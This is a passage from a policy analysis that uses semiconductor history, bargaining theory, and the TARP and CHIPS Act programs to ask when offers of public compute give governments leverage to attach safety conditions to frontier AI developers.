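Sales of integrated circuits show most clearly how this happened. The government figures for 1962 and 1964 are estimates.

| Year | Government purchases | All other purchases | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | Almost none | 100% |
| 1964 | $35 million | $6 million | 85% |
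| 1966 | $78 million | $70 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $115 million | $197 million | 37% |

The government bought nearly thirty times as much in 1968 as in 1962, yet its share fell by almost two-thirds, partly because its early orders had brought prices down to a level that other buyers could afford. Similarly, the SAGE order had dominated IBM's young computer business, but it would have been one large contract among many by 1962, when the company's revenue reached $2.6 billion.

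A company that sells nearly all its chips for missiles and spacecraft loses nothing by designing for them. By 1979, however, military and aerospace customers accounted for only 10 percent of American semiconductor sales. According to Slomovic, suppliers found these customers unattractive because they needed chips that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, insisted on their own reliability tests, wanted the same part for the whole life of a weapon, and ordered in unpredictable quantities. Suppliers preferred to design for computers, calculators and cars. By the 1970s, chips made to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, although they could survive harsher conditions. The relationship has not recovered, and the Potomac Institute, a research organization near Washington, writes that chipmakers see the Defense Department as "a minor customer with unusual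 needs and inconvenient methods for doing business."

Those methods were partly the government's own choice. Slomovic describes officials in the 1980s who demanded formal guarantees, ran more audits and avoided untried suppliers for fear of bad publicity. In the 1950s and 1960s the armed services had been willing to buy from newcomers, which was one reason companies competed to please the military.

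The growth of commercial sales also doesn't explain the last part of the decline in the federal share of R&D funding. At computer hardware makers, that share fell from 6 percent in 1990 to 0.6 percent in 1995. The industry's own R&D also shrank by about two-thirds, according to official statistics, so federal money must have fallen even faster. Some of the drop may be an artifact, because statisticians classify each company by its main business and may have moved IBM from hardware to software. Flamm doubts that this accounts for the whole drop.

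The government kept its influence longest where it remained a large buyer. The Department of Energy and its predecessor needed the fastest computers available to design nuclear weapons, so they ordered machines in advance, paid before delivery and subsidized development. The government also continued to fund most computer science in universities, where it still paid for between 65 and 75 percent of mathematics and computing R&D in the 1980s and 1990s.

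### VHSIC

The Pentagon tried to regain influence over the direction of chip technology with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program, which it launched in 1980 to develop advanced chips for weapons. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years, but the program lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million. That was about $90 million a year, or roughly 5 percent of what Texas Instruments alone earned from integrated circuits in 1985.

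The conditions were strict. The Pentagon could classify the technology, exports needed licenses, and contracts limited what companies could publish. The rules covered manufacturing methods as well as finished chips, so they could affect a company's products for other customers. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices both cited possible security restrictions as a reason for staying out. Contracts for the first chips went to six companies that already had military business: Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW and Westinghouse.

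Even these companies resisted the terms. They had invested about $300 million of their own money and wanted to use the results commercially, while the Pentagon wanted to limit commercial use and pass the technology to other defense contractors. The companies drafted their own rules for commercial sales and submitted them for approval. IBM combined its VHSIC designs with technology it already owned, which the Pentagon could not force it to share.

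The contractors produced working chips, and Slomovic reports that they met the technical goals of the first phase. But the chips reached few weapons. By 1988, only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving circuit boards that used them. According to a Los Angeles Times commentary, *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, five of the six contractors had made chips too specialized for wide commercial use. Mowery concludes that the program failed to meet its objectives and showed how little influence the government had left in a commercial market. Flamm likewise thinks the Pentagon got little for its billion dollars.

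Besides market share, another problem was that the managers of weapons programs were reluctant to rely on expensive new chips. A more willing buyer might have got better results from the same contractors. But that reluctance doesn't easily explain Intel's refusal. In 1988 Intel was preparing a processor with over a million transistors and finer features than the first VHSIC chips, and General Electric and Raytheon were developing similar chips with their own money. The Pentagon had offered to pay for progress the industry was making anyway, on terms that would have made the results harder to sell.

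Sematech, a consortium founded in 1987, avoided the conflict by working on commercial chip manufacturing. The government paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Its founders wanted the member companies, which competed directly, to share sensitive manufacturing knowledge, but they never did. In the 1960s, chipmakers had given rivals some of that knowledge to qualify for military orders. By the late 1980s, they would not do so for $100 million a year, and Sematech turned to improving cooperation between chipmakers and the firms that made their equipment.

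### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI developers never depended on the government as Engineering Research Associates did. They grew on private capital and now sell to a large commercial market, which puts them closer to Intel's position in 1980 than to a chipmaker's in 1962. The public share of AI supercomputers has fallen sharply since 2019, but this is mainly a change in who owns the machines, not a sign that OpenAI or Anthropic stopped building what the government ordered.

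In the 1970s, the government was still a leading buyer of the most powerful computers even after it lost its influence over the market for ordinary ones. Governments have no similar position in AI, because private companies own most of the largest machines. The commercial market is also still growing quickly, so a public compute program with a fixed budget will make up a smaller share of demand each year, much as the Apollo and Minuteman orders did.

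The government's leverage also depends on what it asks for. In the 1950s and 1960s, most of what it obtained concerned the performance of the goods it was buying and whether a second factory could make them. A safety-testing condition on an AI model would affect every customer of that model. The nearest parallel is VHSIC's security rules, which drove away companies that had other buyers. A safety-testing condition would probably be easier to impose than this parallel suggests, because a test may only delay a sale, whereas classification can prevent it.

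The early orders worked because they were for things that almost nobody else would buy. Government demand for fifty computers helped persuade IBM to build the 650, and government purchases of a few million dollars' worth of chips made up the whole market in 1962. A government might have similar influence today over a product that AI companies could make but have no customers for, perhaps a data center with much stronger protection against theft. Compute for training models is a poor candidate because developers are already competing to buy it. Mowery considers it an open question whether policies that worked in the infancy of computing would work in more mature industries.

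## When does an offer of compute give a government bargaining power?

A frontier developer that rents compute from several clouds can turn down a government's offer of time on a public machine, much as Intel turned down the Pentagon's chip program. Bargaining economists have worked out how much each side can ask for in such a deal, and applying their results to offers of compute takes only simple arithmetic.

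### The developer's decision

A developer has reason to accept an offer when:

value of the public compute − cost of the conditions ≥ value of the outside option

Economists call this requirement the participation constraint. The outside option is the best the developer can do if it refuses the offer. The cost of the conditions excludes anything the developer would have done anyway.

Suppose that time on a public machine is worth $100 million to a developer, which could rent the same hours from a commercial cloud for $20 million. Renting would leave it $80 million better off, while free public hours would leave it $100 million better off, minus the cost of any conditions the government attached. The developer should therefore accept the offer only if the conditions cost it no more than $20 million. The limit is the market price of the hours rather than the value of the research, because the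 developer could do the same research on rented chips.

The limit is lower for a developer that would not have paid the market price. If the hours were worth only $10 million to the developer, it would refuse conditions that cost more than that. Fees, a slow application process and the work of adapting software to an unfamiliar machine reduce the limit further.

This reasoning assumes that the developer can rent as many chips as it wants at the market price. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a statement in Anthropic's stock-market filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. During a shortage, extra chip-hours are worth whatever the developer could earn with them, which may be well above the usual rent.

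Long contracts can also reduce what a developer would save by using public compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed compute deals worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. Moving work to a public machine from the chips it is committed to renting would save Anthropic nothing, because it would owe the rent anyway. Public compute would help only if Anthropic had more work than its chips could handle.

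### How the two sides divide the gains

The participation constraint gives the most costly conditions that a developer would accept. The two sides may well settle on something milder. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out what two people should agree on if they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He required that no other available deal be better for both, that people in identical positions gain equally, and that removing options they would not have chosen leave the result unchanged. Only one rule meets all these requirements. The two sides choose the deal that maximizes:

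(developer's payoff − its payoff without a deal) × (government's payoff − its payoff without a deal)

If they can also transfer money to each other, the rule becomes simpler:

developer's payoff = its payoff without a deal + ½ × (total value of the deal − both sides' payoffs without a deal)

Each side gets what it would have had without the deal, plus half of the extra value the deal creates. If one side has more bargaining power, it gets more than half of that extra value.

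Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, modeled the offers and counteroffers that Nash left out. In one version the two sides want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, both versions lead to Nash's solution. When impatience is the main pressure, the more patient side gets the larger share.

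These models also show that "without a deal" can mean either what each side receives while the talks continue or what it would get by leaving them. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that the second amount often doesn't matter, a result called the outside-option principle. If a developer would get $50 million from a deal, it cannot credibly threaten to leave for an alternative worth $30 million, so the alternative has no effect on the terms. If the alternative is worth $80 million, the government must match it and keeps only what remains. If both sides have better alternatives, they make no deal.

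The table applies the principle to the hours worth $100 million. It assumes that the machine already exists and costs the government nothing extra to run, that the two sides are equally patient, and that each dollar the conditions cost the developer is worth a dollar to the government.

| Market price of the same hours | Developer's gain from renting | Cost of agreed conditions if it must leave the talks to rent | Cost of agreed conditions if it can rent during the talks |
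|---|---|---|---|
| None available | None | $50 million | $50 million |
| $70 million | $30 million | $50 million | $35 million |
| $20 million | $80 million | $20 million | $10 million |

The last column is closer to a frontier developer's position, because the developer would keep its rented chips running throughout the negotiation. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein similarly argue that the relevant payoffs in wage talks during a strike are what each side receives while the strike lasts. A developer that loses little from a long negotiation can hold out for easier conditions.

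Laboratory tests of the theory have had mixed results. In *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), the outside-option principle performed well against the conventional method, which treats every alternative as the payoff without a deal. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the players' patience, their alternatives, the risk that the talks would end and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the theory's exact predictions. For example, players with no alternative demanded more than predicted. But when the predicted outcome changed, behavior tended to change in the same direction. The theory is therefore a better guide to what strengthens a government's position than to the dollar value of the conditions it could get.

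Many public programs publish fixed terms and don't haggle. In theory, a side that makes a final offer can take nearly all the gains, so in the table's last row the government could ask for conditions that cost up to $20 million. It is hard to convince the developer that the offer is final. Published rules help, because the official who runs the program may have no authority to change them. A queue of other applicants also helps, because the machine won't stand idle if the developer declines. But if the government wants to influence OpenAI in particular, a university team can't take OpenAI's place, and OpenAI's negotiators will know that.

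### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a government offers a frontier developer 10,000 H100s for a year. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, close to the transaction price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the offer is worth:

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $3 = $263 million

The compute on offer is worth about $250 million, or 0.5 percent of OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill for 2026. In return, the government requires safety tests that delay the developer's next model by one month. The developer has annual revenue of $30 billion, about Anthropic's rate in spring 2026, and expects the model to add 10 percent, or $3 billion a year. A one-month delay therefore costs it a twelfth of that, or $250 million.

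The table compares this developer with a startup that has $20 million of revenue. The government offers the startup 1,000 chips on the same condition.

| | Frontier developer | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of the compute | $263 million | $26.3 million |
| Compute as a share of annual revenue | 0.9% | 131% |
| Cost of a one-month delay | $250 million | $0.17 million |
| Gain from accepting | $13 million | $26.1 million |

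The frontier developer makes a net gain of $13 million, but less than two more days of delay, or a modest bill for lawyers and engineers, would eliminate it. The startup gains more than its annual revenue. It might value the chips at less than the market price, since it could never have afforded to rent them. But even if they were worth only $5 million to it, that would be 30 times the cost of the delay.

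Lost revenue overstates the cost of the delay, because a developer also avoids the expense of serving the customers it doesn't have. But customers who switch to a competitor may not come back, and frontier developers' revenue has grown since the spring. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. At that rate, the same delay would cost $560 million in revenue. Even if the company avoided half of that in expenses, the offer would not cover the rest.

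A frontier developer has a much better reason to accept a condition that costs every company the same amount than one that delays its products. If the government asked for a $20 million security upgrade and no delay, the startup would lose most of its gain, while the frontier developer would still come out $243 million ahead. That is a noticeable sum even for Anthropic, which Tully reports had adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, although it also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

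### Conditions on one model or on the whole company

A government can apply its conditions only to the work that a developer does on the public machine, so the developer can choose to put unimportant work there. It might train small experimental models on the public chips and move the private chips this frees up to its next major release. The experimental models would meet every condition, but the major release would benefit from the extra compute without having to meet any.

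Frontier developers have plenty of work they could move in this way. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Gan, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third of it spent on serving customers. An offer of 10,000 chips would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, which was 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

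The government could prohibit such swaps, but it would struggle to detect them. It can see what runs on its own machines but not how the developer uses the private chips this frees. Even full access to the developer's records might not be enough to identify a swap. Gan notes that telling safety research from capabilities research is harder than detecting the use of compute, and that legitimate safety research can also make models more capable.

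To prevent this avoidance, the government could apply a condition to the whole company, or to the company's most capable model wherever it is trained. The condition then costs the company more as it grows, while the value of the compute on offer stays the same. In the worked example, $263 million covers a one-month delay only if the developer's annual revenue is below about $31.5 billion. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the government would have to offer about 21,000 chips to cover the same delay.

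Conditions that require a share of a company's compute have the same problem. OpenAI voluntarily pledged such a share in 2023, when it promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Suppose a government offers OpenAI the 10,000 chips on condition that it spend an additional 1 percent of its compute on safety research. In 2025, when OpenAI's compute bill was $16 billion, the condition would have cost about $160 million, so the offer would have been worth accepting. In 2026 it would cost $500 million, almost twice the value of the chips. The company might recover part of this if the research improved its products, but the gap between the condition's cost and the chips' value would widen again with the next year's bill.

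A government could keep its subsidy in line with the cost of its conditions as a developer grows by offering a fixed percentage of the developer's compute spending. But this would commit the government to a bill that could triple in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Alternatively, the government could ask for something whose cost hardly depends on revenue, such as access for a small team of outside testers before each release. This would be cheap enough for the developer to accept as long as the testers worked alongside its own staff and did not delay the release.

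### Dependence that builds up after acceptance

A developer that has used a government's machine for a year may find it hard to leave. Its engineers have adapted their software to the hardware, its data is stored on site, and a training run may be halfway through. When the agreement comes up for renewal, the government can ask for conditions that cost the developer up to what it would pay to rent similar compute elsewhere, plus the expense of moving.

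Anthropic's rental of chips from SpaceX gives an idea of that expense. Either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion in spare capacity, technical changes and slower service, or between a fifth and a third of the original deal's maximum value of $15 billion a year. The arrangement has since grown to two agreements that cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX has considerable leverage over Anthropic because it could give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March, before the capacity meant to replace them arrives.

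If moving cost the same fraction of the rent in the worked example, leaving the 10,000-chip machine would cost the frontier developer roughly $50–90 million. At renewal, the government could therefore add conditions that cost the developer about that much. This increases the government's bargaining power, but only slightly when the developer has tens of billions of dollars in revenue. A startup that ran everything on the public machine would be much more exposed, since it might have to stop work while it moved.

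Developers can foresee that a government might tighten its conditions once they depend on its machine. A careful developer would ask for terms that stay fixed for several years, or keep its software compatible with commercial clouds so that it could leave quickly. Some would refuse the original offer if they expected stricter conditions later. A government that wants to attract frontier developers may therefore have to promise not to use their dependence on its machine as leverage.

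Dependence can also favor the developer. A government that has built a machine for one company and publicly announced the partnership would be embarrassed if the company left. It might also have no other user ready to take over the machine's capacity. When the agreement comes up for renewal, the government may want to keep it more than the developer does.

### Rival governments

A developer that dislikes one government's conditions may be able to get the same subsidy from another. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein analyze a seller with one item and two possible buyers. The buyer who values the item more gets it, but at a price no lower than the other buyer would have paid. When governments compete for a developer's cooperation, the developer is the seller, and the governments offer easier conditions instead of a higher price.

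Suppose two governments each offer the frontier developer 10,000 free chips, and the developer needs only one of the offers. The first government will accept a deal if its conditions cost the developer at least $40 million, while the second requires at least $100 million. The first will win, but it cannot ask for conditions that cost more than $100 million, or the developer will go to the second. Without a competitor, it could have asked for up to $263 million. If both governments would accept $40 million, competition would push the cost of the conditions down to that amount. If both wanted only to announce a partnership, they might get no meaningful conditions.

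The outcome would depend on how the negotiations were organized. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that the outcome of bargaining among several parties depends heavily on who can talk to whom and when. Governments would compete less if a developer submitted sealed applications to two separate programs than if it could telephone one minister and quote the other's terms. Governments could also agree on minimum conditions, though each would be tempted to quietly make an exception to attract a famous company. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe the same temptation in regulation, where countries may set weaker rules to compete with rivals.

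Competition among developers gives the government more bargaining power. If two of them want the same machine, the government can choose the one that accepts stricter conditions. But neither has reason to accept conditions that would cost it more than the market price of the compute, since both can still rent from a commercial cloud.

### Benefits other than compute

An offer of public compute can come with benefits that no cloud company sells, such as access to government data, the prestige of working with leading scientists, or goodwill from officials who will later decide on regulation and contracts. The market price of the GPU-hours doesn't limit the value of these benefits. If the frontier developer in the worked example valued goodwill at $500 million, it would accept conditions costing up to $763 million.

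These benefits can also grow with the company. A developer with $60 billion of revenue has more to lose from an unfavorable law than one with $6 billion, so it should value political goodwill more. Goodwill can therefore support a company-wide condition better than a fixed number of chips can.

When a developer accepts an offer of compute mainly for the data or goodwill that comes with it, most of the government's leverage comes from those things. A government with useful data could offer access to it on a commercial cloud and attach the same conditions. If the developer wants goodwill, the machine may be little more than an occasion for officials and executives to work together. If the developer would still accept the offer without the compute, the number of chips is a very poor measure of the government's influence over it.

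Political goodwill is also hard to guarantee. A government can write a number of GPU-hours into a contract, but it can hardly promise favorable treatment in future legislation, and an election may replace the officials who made the deal. Developers should therefore value goodwill less than they would a guaranteed benefit. Prestige is more certain, but a company can often get it just by announcing that it has joined a program, before meeting any demanding conditions.

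### Can a small offer tip the balance?

A small payment can change a large decision if the costs and benefits are nearly equal. Suppose a safety test would cost a frontier developer $250 million and bring it $200 million in benefits, through fewer accidents and more trust from customers. The developer would not run the test on its own, because it would lose $50 million, but an offer of chips worth $263 million would easily change its mind. The test might also prevent harm to other people that far exceeds these sums, so even a program that is tiny beside a $50 billion compute bill could do a lot of good.

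The argument is sound, but it applies only to conditions whose net cost to the developer is above zero and below the value of the offer. If the net cost is below zero, the developer collects the subsidy for a test it would have run anyway. If the net cost were equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $2.5 billion, an offer of $263 million would succeed about one time in ten.

A government can't easily tell which case it is dealing with. The developer knows its own costs better than anyone and has good reason to sound reluctant, because that may bring a larger offer or an easier condition. Nash's solution assumes that each side fully knows the other's preferences, which is perhaps its least realistic assumption here.

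Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down development only if the whole industry does. If he is right, a government would gain little by offering Anthropic chips in return for admitting evaluators. A small offer would not come close to making up for a slowdown by Anthropic alone, since the company would fall behind its competitors. It would lose much less if they slowed down too, so a government could make a condition take effect only once all the leading developers had accepted it. Each company's main reason to accept would then be that its rivals were bound too, and a modest amount of compute might be enough to overcome any remaining doubts.

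An offer of public compute may sway individual teams inside a company more easily than the company as a whole. A safety team that cannot get enough chips from its managers might value public compute well above the market price. It could agree to publish its own results in return, but it probably couldn't commit the company to delaying a product. The managers could also respond by giving the team fewer of the company's chips, and part of the subsidy would then in effect support other projects.

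Subsidized compute can also affect safety when the government attaches no conditions to it. Jensen and colleagues model a race between developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the competitors' total performance, and a more powerful system may be harder to make safe. When one developer's compute gets slightly cheaper, overall safety can fall because the extra performance outweighs the extra safety work. When its compute gets so cheap that the others can no longer compete, it can concentrate on safety, and the risk of disaster approaches zero.

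In that model, the subsidy lowers the price of every unit of compute, and no developer can leave the race. But a fixed block of 10,000 chips would not change what OpenAI or Anthropic pays for the next chip it rents, so it should have little effect on how either company divides its spending. It could matter more to a smaller developer that is trying to catch up and might get much of its compute from the program. The government would then have to make sure that its safety conditions did more good than the added competition did harm.

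## Who accepts conditional public compute, and who stays away?

Universities and small companies are the main users of public compute in the United States, Britain and the EU. No published allocation from the main programs has gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. The programs are designed for other users and offer tiny amounts of compute by a frontier developer's standards, so these companies' absence doesn't show that they object to the conditions. The American bank rescue of 2008–09 and the chip subsidies of 2022 are better evidence of how large companies choose between conditional public money and doing without it.

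### The users

In the table, the counts for NAIRR come from Bruch, those for the largest machine in Britain's AIRR come from the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*, and those for the EU's shared supercomputers come from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories Update* (2026).

| Program | Users | Period |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, US | About 900 research teams and educators | January 2024 to mid-2026 |
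| Isambard-AI, UK | About 1,000 projects with over 4,000 users | First year, to mid-2026 |
| EuroHPC, EU | 2,334 projects | December 2021 to January 2026 |

NAIRR is growing quickly. In September 2025, NSF put the number of research teams at just over 400. In Britain, NFCS NetworkPlus (2026) counted about 900 projects and 2,000 users on AIRR's application portal by March 2026, but Bristol's total probably includes many of them. The EuroHPC figure covers every kind of scientific computing. The EU's 19 AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with data and technical help for AI developers, are still opening, so they probably account for only a small part of that figure.

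The rules favor small users. One of AIRR's routes admits only small and medium-sized companies. Two others are open to industry in general, so a large developer with a British office could perhaps apply, but it could get at most 150,000 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that is worth $450,000, less than OpenAI spends on compute in five minutes. According to LUMI, a supercomputing center in Finland, the AI Factories are free for startups and smaller AI companies, and other industrial users can pay commercial rates. A frontier developer that paid those rates would be an ordinary customer with little reason to accept special conditions.

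Startups have been eager to apply. Britain offers them up to 1 million GPU-hours each on AIRR through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* named the first six recipients in April 2026. The government describes one of them, Cosine, as a "frontier lab", but Tarre's (2026) *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* reports that it received 500,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 57 chips running for a year. Even at an H100's top speed, that is less than 0.5% of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4.

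Within three months, the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran continuously.

In 2023, the EU launched a competition for AI startups that attracted similar interest. AndroGuider's *Unbabel Among First AI Startups to Win Millions of GPU Training Hours* (2024) reports that the four winners, chosen from 94 proposals, shared 8 million GPU-hours. Among the users of these programs, the French company Mistral came closest to being a frontier developer. According to the same article, Mistral was a few months old when it took part in a pilot on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, in the summer of 2023, and it used the machine only for small experiments.

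Governments in India, South Korea and China do support some of their countries' leading model developers, but those companies have fewer alternatives.

### What users have agreed to

AIRR's users must work in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Startups that apply through the Sovereign AI fund also go through background checks and must obey British law, including copyright law, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. Several of the first six gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments, so the state may end up owning part of them. The winners of the EU competition had to publish their findings or release their models under an open license for non-commercial use.

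None of these terms requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities. The EU came closer in 2023, when it planned to admit only companies that met its guidelines for responsible AI, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens access to supercomputers to accelerate AI development*. Most of the conditions require things that a university or a local startup would do anyway, so the long queues of applicants are weak evidence of how developers would react to a demanding safety condition.

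### Frontier companies as contributors

OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia take part in NAIRR as contributors. NSF lists $30 million of support from Nvidia, including $24 million of computing on its cloud platform, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI pledged up to $1.25 million in access to its models. Together, these three pledges exceed the $35 million that NSF is paying for five years of NAIRR's operations center. Amazon, Google, Meta and Anthropic also contribute, though some of the gifts are small. Anthropic, for example, offered ten climate researchers access to its Claude model.

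This weakens NSF's position if it ever wants to impose conditions on these companies. It can't pressure Microsoft by threatening to withhold cloud credits that Microsoft donated. The donors, however, have some say over the research. OpenAI, for example, chose to reserve most of its credits for work on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society.

### Adverse and favorable selection

A government that attaches a safety condition to public compute faces adverse selection, in which an offer tends to attract the parties its author least needs to reach. This happens because the government can't see how much the condition would change each developer's behavior. Similarly, an insurer that charges everyone the same price tends to attract the customers most likely to make a claim. The developers with the least compute are the keenest to apply, and they are also the least likely to train a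 dangerous model. If nobody checks compliance, the offer may also attract careless developers, who can get the government's endorsement without changing anything.

When the government checks whether developers keep their promises, careful developers can be more likely to volunteer than careless ones, which economists call favorable selection. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly loses little by promising to do so, while a careless one would have to change a lot.

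Suppose a government offers three developers $50 million of compute each if they let independent experts test their models before release. The figures are illustrative.

| Developer | Cost of the condition | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with a small model | $1 million | Accepts | Experts test a model that poses little danger |
| Careful frontier developer | $5 million | Accepts | Very little, since it already runs similar tests |
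| Careless frontier developer | $300 million | Refuses | None |

The tests would cost the careless developer a lot because they would probably find problems that it would have to fix before release. Those problems are also why the government wants the tests. The government could persuade this developer with an offer of more than $300 million, but if it had to give all three developers the same terms, its bill would rise from $100 million to over $900 million. Offering the money only to the careless developer would be cheaper, but it would reward carelessness, and the other frontier developer might decide to become careless too.

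### A voluntary program in the chemical industry

Researchers have measured these effects most carefully in environmental programs. In 1988, the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies promised to pollute less and operate more safely, but in the early years no outside auditor checked whether they did, and the association did not punish those that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) found that dirtier companies were more likely to join.

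Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated how membership affected pollution at 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001 in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. They used the air emissions that plants report to the government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. Companies had chosen whether to join, so simply comparing members with nonmembers would have been misleading. They therefore used company characteristics that affected the chance of joining but should not have directly affected pollution at a given plant. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year at the time.

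The estimate relies on a hard-to-test assumption about those company characteristics. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that a public promise alone improves behavior. A compute program would have one advantage over Responsible Care, because the operator of a public machine can stop the work of a user who breaks the rules. That threat would deter a startup that depends on the machine, but it would have little effect on a frontier developer with a million chips elsewhere.

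### Banks that repaid early

In October 2008, the US Treasury began buying shares in banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). It eventually put about $205 billion into 707 banks through the part of the program open to banks generally. The first nine, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, had little choice, because officials pressed them all to take the money so that investors wouldn't single out the weak ones.

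Congress made the conditions much stricter after these banks had joined. In February 2009, it banned most bonuses for the five top executives and the next 20 best-paid employees at any bank that had received $500 million or more. But the same law made it easier to leave by dropping a rule that banks had to raise private capital before repaying early. Regulators still wanted evidence that the largest banks could manage without support.

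In June, the Treasury allowed ten large banks to repay $68 billion. Bank of America left the program in December by repaying $45 billion, about $19 billion of which it raised from investors. At the time, it was trying to hire a new chief executive, and a government official had to approve what it paid its top staff.

*Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) studied which banks repaid in 2009 and which stayed in the program. Banks whose chief executives had been highly paid in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early, as were larger banks, banks with more capital, and those that had raised money from private investors that year. *Assessing TARP* (Bayazitova and Shivdasani, 2012) found that stronger banks also tended not to join the program.

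Banks had other reasons to leave besides the pay limits. The government's shares carried a 5 percent dividend, and banks disliked being known as recipients of a rescue. Large, healthy banks also tend to pay their executives well, so it is hard to tell how many would have stayed under looser pay rules. But the order in which banks left fits the theory of outside options. Those that could raise money elsewhere left within months, while hundreds of mostly small banks were still in the program at the end of 2011, so the pay limits lasted longest at banks whose bonuses had caused the least public anger.

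A frontier developer that had accepted public compute could leave more easily than the banks left TARP. It would have no capital to repay and wouldn't need a regulator's permission to move its work to a commercial cloud. It also took a financial crisis to bring the strongest banks into TARP.

### Chipmakers that accepted

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing, research and training, and introduced a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories. Large companies accepted its conditions, though several complained about them. The Commerce Department's final award announcements, from late 2024, give the size of the grants and the investments they supported.

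| Company | Grant, up to | Planned US investment | Grant as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Nearly $90 billion | 9% |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | Over $65 billion | 10% |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Over $37 billion | 13% |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | Over $18 billion | 9% |

The grant and the tax credit together covered roughly a third of a project's cost. But a company could claim the credit without applying for a grant, so it had to decide whether the grant, about a tenth of the investment, was worth the conditions attached. A recipient of more than $150 million had to offer the government a share of any unexpectedly high profits and provide a plan for its workers' child care. Recipients also agreed not to significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

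The limit on expansion in China applied to the whole company, not just the subsidized factory, so a company could not get around it by moving work to another site, the way an AI developer could get around a condition on a single machine by moving work to another machine. But American export controls already made it difficult to expand advanced production in China, so the companies gave up less by accepting the limit than it might appear.

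The government also kept some control after the companies signed, because it paid out each grant as the recipient reached construction and production milestones. In August 2025, it used this control to convert $8.9 billion of Intel's unpaid grants and other awards into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that TSMC's executives had discussed giving back their subsidies if the government asked for shares in TSMC too. Intel was losing money and had a large investment program to finance, whereas TSMC was highly profitable and could pay for its own factories.

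A grant worth a tenth of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 would be $5 billion. None of the public programs for researchers and startups offers any company even $5 million. The CHIPS Act also subsidized factories that its recipients found expensive to build and run in the United States. TSMC had announced a factory in Arizona in 2020, but its costs there were higher than in Taiwan, and a subsidy could cover part of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic already find it profitable to rent chips at the market price, so a compute subsidy would not be offsetting a similar extra cost.

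### Why smaller users may still matter

A condition that reaches only universities and startups could affect frontier AI later, because one of today's small users may become a frontier developer. Within about two years of trying Leonardo, Mistral was among Europe's most valuable AI companies. Habits formed early, such as keeping good records of training runs or inviting outside testers, might survive as a company grows. But the legal obligation usually ends with the grant, and a company that no longer needs public compute can drop a habit that slows it down. If the Sovereign AI fund also bought shares in Cosine or another recipient, it could raise safety concerns with the company as a shareholder long after the GPU-hours had run out, although the government's stated purpose for investing is to capture some of the financial value.

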